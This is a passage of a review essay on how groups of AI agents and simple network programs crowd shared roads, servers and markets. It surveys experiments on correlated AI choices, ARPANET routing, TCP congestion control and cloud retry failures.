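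People did this without knowing what share of their group was automated. Asked afterwards, they guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average for groups that were actually 25%, 50% and 75% automated. They seem to have learned from their own travel times which road was usually fast.

The statistical evidence that more AI drivers cause more imbalance depends on the eight sets of groups being independent. Imbalance rose with the number of AI drivers in all eight, which gives a p-value of 0.004 under that assumption. But Ezaki and colleagues recruited some sets at the same time, and treating those as single units raises the p-value to 0.06 or 0.25, the lowest values possible with so few units. The groups with more AI drivers also tended to start later. These problems matter less than they might, because every group with 15 AI drivers was more unbalanced than every group with fewer, and simple counting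 explains the difference.

### AI agents with jobs and deadlines

Unlike a crowded road, which slows down, an overloaded server may reject requests. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 AI agents one job each and four rounds to complete it. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. When a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which to accept, and the rejected agents could try again.

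When both servers were working, agents running on GPT-6 Luna switched servers together if they could see how many requests each server had received. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose server A first, and the ten whose requests failed all moved to server B. B could take only two of them, and the other eight all returned to A. When the researchers hid the counts, most rejected agents tried A again and the jobs finished sooner.

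In the main experiment, A was down for the first two rounds and then recovered, but the agents' status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as down in the last round before the deadline. The request counts, which caused a stampede in another situation, were valuable here because they showed any job that had succeeded on A. In one comparison, agents on Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of their deadlines with the counts and 74% without them.

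The counts could include a success on A only after an agent had tried A. In controlled tests where the agents had used only B, none of 1,152 decisions went to A unless the prompt explained that a failed server could recover. Once agents learned of a success on A, the difficulty was sharing the capacity rather than finding it.

To isolate that difficulty, Ezaki and colleagues set up a final round with nine agents left. The servers could complete eight jobs, six on A and two on B. If all nine agents choose A, only six jobs finish. This isn't an equilibrium, because each agent has a 6 in 9 chance of finishing its job on A but would be certain to finish it by moving alone to B. If each agent independently chose A with a probability of about 0.74, which maximizes the average number of finished jobs, that average would be 7.40.

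None of the five models tested reached that figure. Agents on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six jobs. Agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two thirds of their requests to B, the smaller server, and completed only 4.9. In tests with Luna and Haiku, telling the agents that nine of them remained did not solve the problem.

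The harm from crowding depends on how much time and capacity are left. When only six jobs remained, or when there was one more round before the deadline, Haiku's agents still all chose A and lost nothing. Counting unanimous choices as failures would therefore produce false alarms.

### Shared inputs and shared choices

The nine agents in the final round received identical prompts, so they all had the same probability of choosing A. Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

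| Number in the prompt | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| Same for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Different for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

The groups with shared numbers and those with different numbers differed only in which agents acted alike, so comparing them gives unusually clean evidence about correlation. Both used the same set of prompts, arranged differently, and the share of requests to A was nearly the same, at 160 and 158 out of 216 for Sol. Cavagna's agents also responded together to a random signal when they all saw the same one. But the effect of sharing a number depends on the model. Haiku's agents chose A whatever number they saw, and Luna's almost always chose A.

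Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied groups of four agents in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. Each agent had to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. The group's loss was the squared difference between the share of agents that took part and a target of one third. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long string of digits and letters that encodes a number. Agents on GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they used this number to make a random choice, converting it to a fraction between 0 and 1 and taking part if the fraction was below 1/3.

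This worked well when each agent had its own random identifier, with losses close to those of independent choices. When all four agents shared one identifier, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The right share of agents still took part on average, but the loss was 3.5 to 3.8 times as high, and greater than if nobody had ever taken part. By the variance formula, this increase implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

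Telling the agents to choose at random and independently of each other reduced the problem, but 61% and 69% of groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous. Different identifiers could also fail, because some common formats begin with the time of creation, so identifiers made in the same millisecond start with the same digits. With these, the fraction was always far below 1/3, and more than 90% of the agents took part.

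An operator who tests one agent at a time might miss the problem with shared identifiers, because each agent takes part about as often as it should. The problem appears only when several agents with the same input act at once.

### The wording and layout of a report

Agents can also respond differently when the same facts are laid out differently. In the server experiment, two status reports contained the same figures, but one gave a single observation time for both servers, while the other gave each server its own time and labelled the figures as delayed. When the prompt explained that server A might recover, the second layout raised the share of agents that tried A from 1% to 99% for Haiku and from 1% to 58% for Luna.

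Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, showed that the description agents receive can determine how the whole group behaves. They placed 17 agents on a circle. In each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of where the others were and chose to move forward, move back or stay put. The agents were given no instruction to gather.

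When the description consisted of six summary numbers, groups on GPT-5.4 mini gathered closely together in all 12 runs. When it was a histogram showing the share of agents in each part of the circle, they never did. Groups on Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite when each action moved an agent further, gathering in every run with the histogram and in none with the summary. The histogram contains more detail than the summary, so the two descriptions differed in content as well as format. But in a separate test with fixed positions, changing only the histogram's labels changed the agents' choices.

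These agents were not competing for anything, and gathering was neither a success nor a failure. The experiment is still relevant to contention because stability depends on how strongly a group responds to a report, which is the slope b in Huberman and Hogg's model. Reformatting the report can change that slope for a language model.

### How far the results carry over

The exact figures are unlikely to hold for other agents, or even for the same ones later. In repeated runs of the same server prompt within about two weeks, the share of Luna's requests that went to A ranged from 27% to 52%. Companies can also change which model they offer under a given name. The travel time of 95 minutes therefore applies only to one model, prompt and game, and a different prompt might give a much better or worse result.

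The experimental setup also makes synchronised behaviour more likely. All the agents in a group usually ran on the same model, had nearly the same instructions and chose at the same moment. Agents in real use serve people with different goals and act at different times, which should spread out their choices. Most real systems also have more than two roads or servers. But one popular product may give thousands of users agents with the same model and hidden instructions, and an outage or a price change can prompt all those agents to act at once. The experiments are a better guide to that situation than to ordinary use.

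Using models from several companies might help, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined different models. Their study of identifiers gives some reason to doubt that it would. Given the same identifiers and a target between one fifth and one third, Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen independently.

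The finding most likely to generalize is that a shared input can make agents act alike even when they don't communicate. It appeared in studies with roads, servers and identifiers, and in models from more than one company. But the same three researchers ran all four studies, so a replication by another team would be more useful than another variation on the design.

Real users can also change their agent's instructions or stop using it, which the experiments did not allow. Someone whose agent spent 95 minutes every day on a crowded road beside an empty one would probably do so, and that might end a frozen state long before round 100. Such intervention would be less likely to help if the losses were small or if users never saw how long the other road would have taken.

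## Experiments on whether better models make groups less stable

If many users adopt a better model, their agents may all make the same choice. On a crowded road or server, the harm from that similarity could outweigh the benefit of the model's better judgement.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, making independent errors, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. They prove, under two mild conditions, that an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm gains by using it, whatever the other firm does, even though the two firms' hires are worse in total than if both had used their own rankings.

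Sharing a ranking harms the firm that hires second, because it has to take the second-ranked candidate. If it used an independent ranking, it could often hire that ranking's top candidate.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5, a firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time. An algorithm with a factor of 0.46 does so 59.8% of the time.

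| | First to hire | Second to hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own rankings | 1.43 | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 1.47 | 1.00 | 2.47 |

Neither firm wants to go back. Alone, a firm that returned to its own ranking would average 1.23 instead of 1.24.

But the loss is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that a shared algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. So the argument shows that similarity can cancel the benefit of accuracy, but not that it usually does. The argument also covers only one round of hiring, without feedback between rounds.

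### Overload in groups of three and four

Mori and Johnson tested the idea on repeated contention, in 43 runs of the El Farol game with three or four AI agents. The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. With four agents and room for two, groups using the larger models overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups using the smaller models. The coin-flip benchmark for that setting is 31.25%. For the runs with three agents and room for one, it is 25.9%.

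Mori and Johnson admit that the comparison does not isolate model size. The runs also differed in the agents' personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness, and the overload rates come without confidence intervals. In groups of three on the larger models, the prompts alone raised overload from 25% when all the agents had a "risk-averse" prompt to 89% when they all had an "optimist" one. That difference is more than three times the gap between larger and smaller models.

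The coin-flip benchmark is also an odd standard for these agents, because their scoring rule made overload more likely. An agent scored +1 for going when the bar was not overloaded or staying at home when it was, and −1 otherwise. Suppose each of four agents goes with probability p. An agent that goes wins if at most one of the other three goes, which has probability (1 − p)²(1 + 2p). An agent that stays at home wins only if all three others go, which has probability p³. These probabilities are equal when p is about 0.65, and the bar is then overloaded in 57% of rounds. Independent, self-interested agents at this equilibrium would therefore overload the bar slightly more often than the smaller models did.

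Some equilibria even have an overload in every round. If the same three agents always go to the bar, they always lose, but any one of them who stayed at home would also lose, because the bar would be uncrowded with only two people in it. An overload rate far above the benchmark therefore does not by itself show that the agents were thinking alike.

The 72.5% overload rate and another figure in the paper can't describe the same runs. An overload takes at least three of the four agents, so at that rate the average agent must have joined an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models into a behavioural group whose members joined an overload in only 21% of rounds on average.

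*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) used a larger group but only one model, GPT-4o. Its 20 agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle and could send messages to others nearby. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. The prompt gave the agents no goal, but most of them went to the bar anyway, and in all ten runs attendance settled slightly above the comfortable level. Agents inside stayed put in 42% of their actions when the bar was crowded and 76% when it was not. Those who had been inside longest were the least likely to leave.

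This is mild, persistent overcrowding rather than a sudden rush. The agents moved one step at a time from different places, which spread out their arrivals. They also expressed a wish for company in their messages, and this may have outweighed the discomfort. The experiment can't show whether a better model would have done better or worse.

Overuse can also happen without oscillation. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that groups of four AI agents depleted a shared energy reserve, as herders deplete Hardin's pasture, when demand exceeded the reserve's maximum refill rate.

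### Five levels of sophistication

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports a second experiment that seems to support the same conclusion. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. They ran on language models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, small enough that a phone or a car might run them without an internet connection.

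The models did not reason about the game. Each round, a model received a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next number. Separate code, which knew the capacity C, added up the probabilities that the model gave to numbers no higher than C. The total served as the agent's estimate of the chance that there would be room. Depending on a setting called its disposition, the agent then tended to follow this estimate or do the opposite. Johnson compared five levels:

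| Level | How the agents decide |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips with probability C/7 |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to results |
| 3 | Different models, with fixed dispositions |
| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapt to results |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form "tribes" |

When capacity was less than about half the population, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When capacity was well above half, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overloads. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps or harms.

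But level 1 agents differ from the others in what they know, as well as in how simple they are. They request at exactly the rate that fills the capacity, while the other agents never learn what the capacity is. The average number of requests at level 5 stayed at three or four out of seven even when capacity was plentiful. Agents who tossed a fair coin would also average three and a half requests, whatever the capacity. The table compares these coin-tossing agents with level 1.

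| Capacity (of 7 agents) | Overload with coin flips at C/7 | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between capacities of three and four, about half the population, as Johnson's levels do. At a capacity of one, level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for fair coins. A population with no models, no learning and no tribes would therefore produce much the same crossover. Rarely overloading the resource at high capacity isn't much of an achievement either, since fair coins leave nearly half of it idle at a capacity of six.

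In groups of 15, adding tribes lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%. Johnson argues that tribes limit how many agents can move together, which helps when capacity is scarce. However, Johnson's code sorted the agents into tribes by disposition and set the rules for loyalty and defection, so the experiment shows the effects of tribes but not that AI agents tend to form them. Each of the five levels also added machinery around the models but did not use stronger models.

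### How many agents can profit from the better model

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) asked how large a share of the population could use the better model before its advantage disappeared. They mixed stronger "frontier" agents with weaker "secondary" agents in a minority game that scored each winner +1 and each loser −1.

Suppose the secondary agents lean slightly towards one side, and each chooses it with probability ½ + ε. A frontier agent detects the lean and chooses the opposite side with probability q. On average, a secondary agent adds 2ε to the lead of the favoured side, since it adds one vote with probability ½ + ε and takes one away with probability ½ − ε. A frontier agent reduces the lead by 2q − 1. If frontier agents are a share f of the population, the two pulls balance when

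2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f

which gives the threshold

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, this fraction is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In a population of 100, 45 of the 75 secondary agents then choose one side and 30 choose the other, while the 25 frontier agents split 5 and 20, so each side has 50. With fewer frontier agents, the side most of them choose is less crowded, so most of them win.

Above the threshold, the outcome depends on whether frontier agents account for one another's choices. If they all keep following the same rule, their choices create the losing majority. With 50 frontier agents, 40 of them join 20 secondary agents on one side and lose. The frontier agents then average −0.6 per round and the secondary agents +0.2, so the frontier agents' advantage of 0.8 has become a disadvantage of the same size. Chong and colleagues call this *herding*.

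In the alternative, *sharing*, the frontier agents spread out so that the side they prefer stays just below half. Thirty of the 50 then win and 20 lose, so they average +0.2 while the secondary agents average −0.2. The frontier agents' advantage is 2ε/f, here 0.4, which shrinks as more of them arrive but never becomes negative. Above the threshold this advantage no longer depends on q, so a still better model would not help its users, because the winning side is already full.

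Chong and colleagues then ran a pilot with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the frontier model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the secondary one. The agents saw the last three winning sides and their own recent results. The table shows how much more a frontier agent scored per round than a secondary agent. The predictions use ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, both estimated from the pilot. These values put the threshold at 0.14.

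| Frontier agents (of 11) | Measured | Herding predicts | Sharing predicts | Measured with private random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.24 |

The measurements are close to the herding predictions and far from the sharing ones. The correlation between two frontier agents' choices was 0.22 to 0.25, while secondary agents' choices were almost uncorrelated.

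The pilot is much weaker evidence that a lone frontier agent had an advantage in the first place. Its measured advantage of +0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, and the secondary agents' lean was barely distinguishable from zero, which left little for a better model to exploit. Frontier agents that all followed a fixed rule unrelated to the crowd would also do badly in a group of six, because six of 11 agents are the majority whichever side they pick. Chong and colleagues calculate a disadvantage of 0.28 for that case, close to the measured 0.33. The reversal therefore requires only that the frontier agents share a rule, even one that doesn't predict the crowd.

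They also tried to stop the agents from herding by giving each one a private random number every round, which it could use or ignore. In theory this should work if agents use the number often enough. If frontier agents replace a fraction r of their choices with coin flips, their pull on the vote falls from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1). In the example with 50 frontier agents out of 100, they would have to randomise more than two thirds of their choices to keep an advantage. The necessary rate rises with their share of the population, so no fixed rate works for every share. Randomising half of their choices raises the share at which they lose their advantage only from 0.25 to 0.40.

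In the pilot, the private numbers reduced the correlation between frontier agents from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but hardly changed it in groups with three. The numbers did not restore an advantage for frontier agents at any share, and the lone frontier agent lost its advantage. The agents seem to have made little use of the numbers. Only 58% of frontier agents' choices matched the rule of choosing A whenever the number was below one half, against 50% expected by chance. Separate numbers worked much better in the server experiment of Ezaki and colleagues, so the failure may be specific to this model or prompt. The secondary agents also received numbers, which makes the effect on frontier agents harder to isolate.

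### Traders who read the same commentary

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that capability itself makes models more alike. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They then removed the part of each model's trades that was proportional to the price gap. What remained was more strongly correlated between pairs of capable models than between pairs of weak ones. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

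Adding agents does not cancel out what they have in common, as in Mori and Johnson's variance formula. If each agent's leftover trade has variance σ² and the average correlation is ρ, the variance of the group's average cannot fall below ρσ². Ross and colleagues put this lower limit at 0.010, about half the variance for a single model.

The experiment shows that ρ rises with better models, but not that groups of better models are riskier, because the floor also depends on σ², and better models may make smaller errors. ρ can also rise for harmless reasons. Two good models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's view will count as correlated, because the researchers removed only the response to the price gap. A weak model with erratic answers will correlate poorly with every other model. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they provide weaker statistical evidence than 21 independent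 observations would.

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The true value of the asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. With only AI traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The generally more capable models had larger errors because they traded less boldly. For a given price gap, Flash-Lite placed the largest orders and Sonnet the smallest. Agreement between the traders helped in this market because they agreed on the correct value and stopped placing orders once the price reached it.

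The result changed when every trader received eight comments each round, all saying that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. The error with only AI traders was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were mixed and vague, but with the misleading comments only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

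This result shows how much damage a shared false signal can do, like the shared warnings on the two roads, but it is weak evidence about the effect of capability. The comments told the traders to use the lower value, so a model could go wrong by following instructions. Random traders can't read the comments and so can't be misled by them, which means the comparison favors them. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did worst at choosing whether to buy or sell, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

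### Which comparisons isolate capability

A clean test would change only the model and keep the prompt, rules and group size the same. Chong and colleagues ran one such test as part of their experiment, comparing groups of 11 agents that all used Gemini 3.1 Pro with groups that all used Flash-Lite. The variance of the vote was 2.59 times the coin-flip level with Pro and equal to it with Flash-Lite. The Pro agents lost 0.40 points each per round. The Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 that coin-flippers lose. This is the most direct evidence that a better model can make a group less stable, but it comes from one pair of models and only five runs.

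Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested 16 models with identical prompts and found a pattern that points the other way. They asked a model to name, for example, any city in the world, and told it that it would earn a reward only if another AI model named a different one. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 8% for two different models and 4% for two people. Copies of the newer, larger or reasoning models mostly did better than copies of their older or simpler relatives:

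| Simpler model | Same answer | Stronger model | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | o4-mini | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | Qwen3-32B | 12% |

The pattern has exceptions. Among three smaller DeepSeek models, the one with 8 billion parameters gave the same answer 12% of the time, and the one with 70 billion did so 21% of the time.

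In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. In games where two players gain by choosing different actions, the two most advanced models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better than the equilibrium in which both players randomise. Several of the 11 smaller models came close to the worst possible result. Size did not predict success among the 11.

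These results do not necessarily contradict the minority-game pilot. Models asked to name a city can reason their way to obscure ones, so copies will often choose different cities. In Sinishaw and colleagues' games, the copies probably used their labels as player 1 and player 2 to take different roles, because two copies with identical prompts could do no better than randomise. With only two sides and no labels, a careful agent that works out the best side will pick the same side as its copies. More capable agents may therefore be better at making different choices when the situation gives them something to differ by, but worse when it doesn't. No experiment has yet varied both the model and whether agents have such a cue, and Sinishaw and colleagues left their two strongest models out of the tests with larger teams because of the cost.

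Many of the models are also far weaker than those of late 2026. Johnson's experiments included GPT-2, from 2019, and Takata and colleagues used GPT-4o, from 2024. Even the strongest models in the studies by Mori and Johnson and by Ballestero and colleagues date from 2025. Those results are poor evidence of how current agents behave, particularly where they depend on how well a model reasons about others. Ezaki and colleagues compared more recent models from one family in their server experiment, and found that agents running Claude Opus 5.5 crowded onto the larger server just as agents running the less capable Claude Haiku 5.5 did.

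## Oscillation and herding observed in computer networks

Engineers were measuring these instabilities in working networks before Huberman and Hogg published their model. The agents in these networks were routers and programs that followed short, fixed rules, so they were much simpler than the AI drivers of Ezaki and colleagues. But the traffic was real, and engineers could test a repair by installing it.

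### Routing by measured delay on the ARPANET

The ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the Internet, passed packets of data from node to node, and each node chose its own routes. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes the method nodes used from May 1979. Each node timed the packets on each of its links and averaged the delay over ten seconds. If the average had changed enough, the node sent it to the whole network. All the other nodes recomputed their routes at once and used the path with the lowest total reported delay.

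In light traffic this worked well, because packets hardly queued and a link's delay depended mostly on its speed and length. In heavy traffic the delay came mainly from queues, which changed as soon as the nodes reacted to the report. In Khanna and Zinky's example, two equal links join two regions. Like the programs that all switched back and forth between two servers, the nodes all move their traffic to whichever link had the shorter delay in the last report, so half the capacity between the regions is unused at any moment. The swings also triggered more reports, which took up capacity and processor time.

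The nodes overreacted partly because reported costs varied so widely. A busy 56-kilobit-per-second link could have a reported cost 20 times that of an idle one. Khanna and Zinky used the ARPANET's layout and peak traffic in July 1987 to calculate how the network would respond. An average link lost more than 90% of its traffic if its reported cost rose to four times the normal level, which happened under the old system when the link was 75% full. Traffic on a heavily loaded link could settle at an equilibrium, but only if it started close to it. Otherwise the link swung between overload and idleness.

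In July 1987 the engineers changed how nodes calculated the reported cost but kept the rest of the routing method. Each node converted the measured delay into an estimate of how full the link was and averaged this with its previous estimate. For a typical link, the cost stayed flat until the link was half full, then rose to at most three times its minimum. A full link therefore looked no worse than a detour of two extra links. The cost could change only slightly between reports, and a link that had just come into service started at its highest cost so that traffic moved onto it gradually.

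In the delay equation, a flatter cost means a smaller b, the strength of the agents' response to crowding. The nodes still reacted simultaneously, because staggering their reactions would have required a different packet format. Khanna and Zinky compared peak hours before and after the change:

| | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
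| Average path (links) | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Shortest possible path (links) | 3.97 | 3.24 |
| Time between a node's reports (seconds) | 22 | 26 |

The delay fell by almost half although traffic rose by 13%. The new cost wasn't responsible for all of this, because the shortest possible path also became 18% shorter, and that doesn't depend on how nodes choose routes. If delay is proportional to path length, the shorter paths alone would have cut the delay to about 519 milliseconds, and the remaining three fifths or so of the improvement could be due to the new cost. Packet losses from congestion also dropped sharply as soon as the engineers installed the change, so a coincidence seems unlikely.

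The repair made the swings smaller but did not eliminate them. Khanna and Zinky expected it to work best when traffic consisted of many small flows. A few large flows are harder to balance because each one has to move as a whole.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

The computers at the edge of a network decide how much data to send, and they can overload the network whatever routes the packets take. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced this "congestion collapse" to how computers retransmitted lost packets.

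Most Internet transfers use TCP, a set of rules under which the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive and the sender resends any packet not acknowledged in time. This is sensible for a single sender, since the packet has probably been lost. But when the network is crowded, the packet may only be waiting in a queue. Sending a needless copy then lengthens the queue, which causes more senders to time out. The standard specification suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time before resending. According to Jacobson, that was long enough only if the network was no more than 30% full. At 75%, round-trip times could vary by a factor of 16.

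Jacobson describes the feedback with a simple equation for the load L in successive periods:

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁

Here N is new traffic and γ measures how much of the last period's load carries over, including the extra copies it causes. If γ is 0.5, the load settles at 2N. If the copies raise γ to 1.2, the load eventually grows by 20% per period and doubles about every four periods, even though N has not changed. Senders can stop this only if they reduce their traffic at least as fast as the queues grow.

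Jacobson and Mike Karels changed the software that sends packets, but not the network itself. They made the timer allow for variation in round-trip times as well as the average. If a packet had to be resent more than once, the sender used *exponential backoff*, waiting exponentially longer before each new attempt, for example by doubling the wait.

They also controlled each sender's *window*, the number of unacknowledged packets it may have in transit. A new connection starts with a window of one packet and doubles it every round trip. When a packet is lost, the window drops back to one packet, grows quickly to half its previous size, and then grows by only about one packet per round trip. Senders have to increase their windows cautiously because a network fills up much faster than it can clear a queue. Jacobson warns that if senders raised their windows by a fixed percentage, traffic would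 oscillate wildly.

To test the changes, Jacobson had four machines at the laboratory send a megabyte each to four at the university over a single shared link. With the old software, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, and useful data filled only 75% of the link. With window control, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the senders used the whole link once they had settled. Both runs used the same network, so this test is stronger evidence about the effect of the software than the ARPANET comparison is about the effect of the new cost.

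A result from four connections does not show how the whole Internet will behave, and the problem did not end immediately. Jacobson and Karels (1988) wrote in their November revision of the paper that gateways, the machines that pass packets between networks, commonly dropped 10% of incoming packets. But the design has lasted. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* notes that TCP was still the dominant way to move data when the Internet had more than 3.5 billion users.

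### Connections that slow down and speed up together

Window control makes every connection respond to a lost packet in the same way, so it can also synchronise them. When the queue at a shared link overflows, several connections may lose packets at about the same time. They all cut their windows, which leaves capacity unused, and then enlarge them at a similar pace until the queue overflows again.

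Suppose ten connections share a link that has almost no room for a queue, and each halves its window after a loss. If all ten do this at once, traffic drops from 100% of capacity to 50% and climbs back, averaging 75%. If they take turns, traffic never drops below about 93%. A longer queue reduces the unused capacity, because the link can transmit the waiting packets while the senders recover.

Jacobson's four connections went through a mild version of this. Their total traffic swung up and down for about 20 seconds while each one found a suitable window, then steadied. The test had only four connections, started three seconds apart, so it can't show how thousands would behave. Jacobson thought gateways should signal congestion earlier, when small cuts in traffic could still end it.

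### Retries that keep a service down

Cloud services have the same weakness as the early Internet. A program that gets no reply from a service usually sends its request again. This is the right response to a temporary failure, but if the service is slow because it is overloaded, the retries add to the load.

The result can be a *metastable failure*, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines as a temporary failure whose effects persist after its cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues developed the idea in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) from incidents they had seen in large systems over several years.

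Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests per second, in order of arrival, and its clients make 800. A client that gets no answer within one second abandons that attempt and tries again, up to three more times. If a brief fault lets several thousand requests pile up, each attempt times out before the server reaches it, so every request turns into four. With 3,200 attempts arriving each second, the queue keeps growing after the fault has ended, and the server works at full speed answering attempts that clients have already abandoned. The queue would shrink only if clients made fewer than 250 new requests per second, less than a third of the load the server handled before the fault.

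Amazon's cloud business had a very similar failure on 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that a fault deleted the network address of a database in northern Virginia. By the time engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m., a system that manages physical servers had lost many of its leases, the records it needs before it can start new work on a server. It tried to renew them, but there were so many that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It continued until engineers limited incoming work and, from 4:14 a.m., restarted parts of the system to empty the queues. The system had all its leases back at 5:28 a.m., three hours after engineers fixed the original fault.

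An outage at the software platform GitHub shows how much traffic retries can add. On 17 August 2026, a new peak in demand overloaded some of its load balancers, the machines that spread requests among servers, and logins began to fail. GitHub (2026) reports that most services recovered within about three hours, but the service that issues access tokens for its AI coding assistant, Copilot, needed more than four additional hours. A bug in the code editor VS Code had turned single failed requests into many, raising traffic to the token service from 7,000–9,000 requests per second to 70,000–100,000.

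*Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) points out that the engineers could not realistically update everyone's editor during the outage. They blocked the token requests and then let traffic back in gradually. Because of the bug, this case is less informative than the AWS one about retries that are individually sensible. However, GitHub also blames "optimistic" retry rules in its own systems for overloading load balancers. In a search outage a year earlier, GitHub (2025) found that retries had at first hidden a connection fault, until the queues of retries overwhelmed the load balancers.

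In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for metastable failures. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), they found 22 at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Retries helped to sustain more than half of the 22.

These figures don't show how often retries do harm, because companies mostly write public reports about their most serious incidents. AWS, for example, promises one only for events with broad and significant effects on customers, and nobody reports the many times a retry works. Companies also choose what to include. GitHub's first report gives precise traffic figures but, as Surfing Complexity complains, almost nothing about how the engineers worked out what was wrong.

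Brooker (2021) thinks that Bronson and colleagues overstate how new the idea of metastable failure is, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well. The collapse of 1986 supports that view. Researchers have recently tried to predict which services are vulnerable before they fail. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulations and emulated services, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model that predicts whether a system has a metastable state.

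### Why random retry times help

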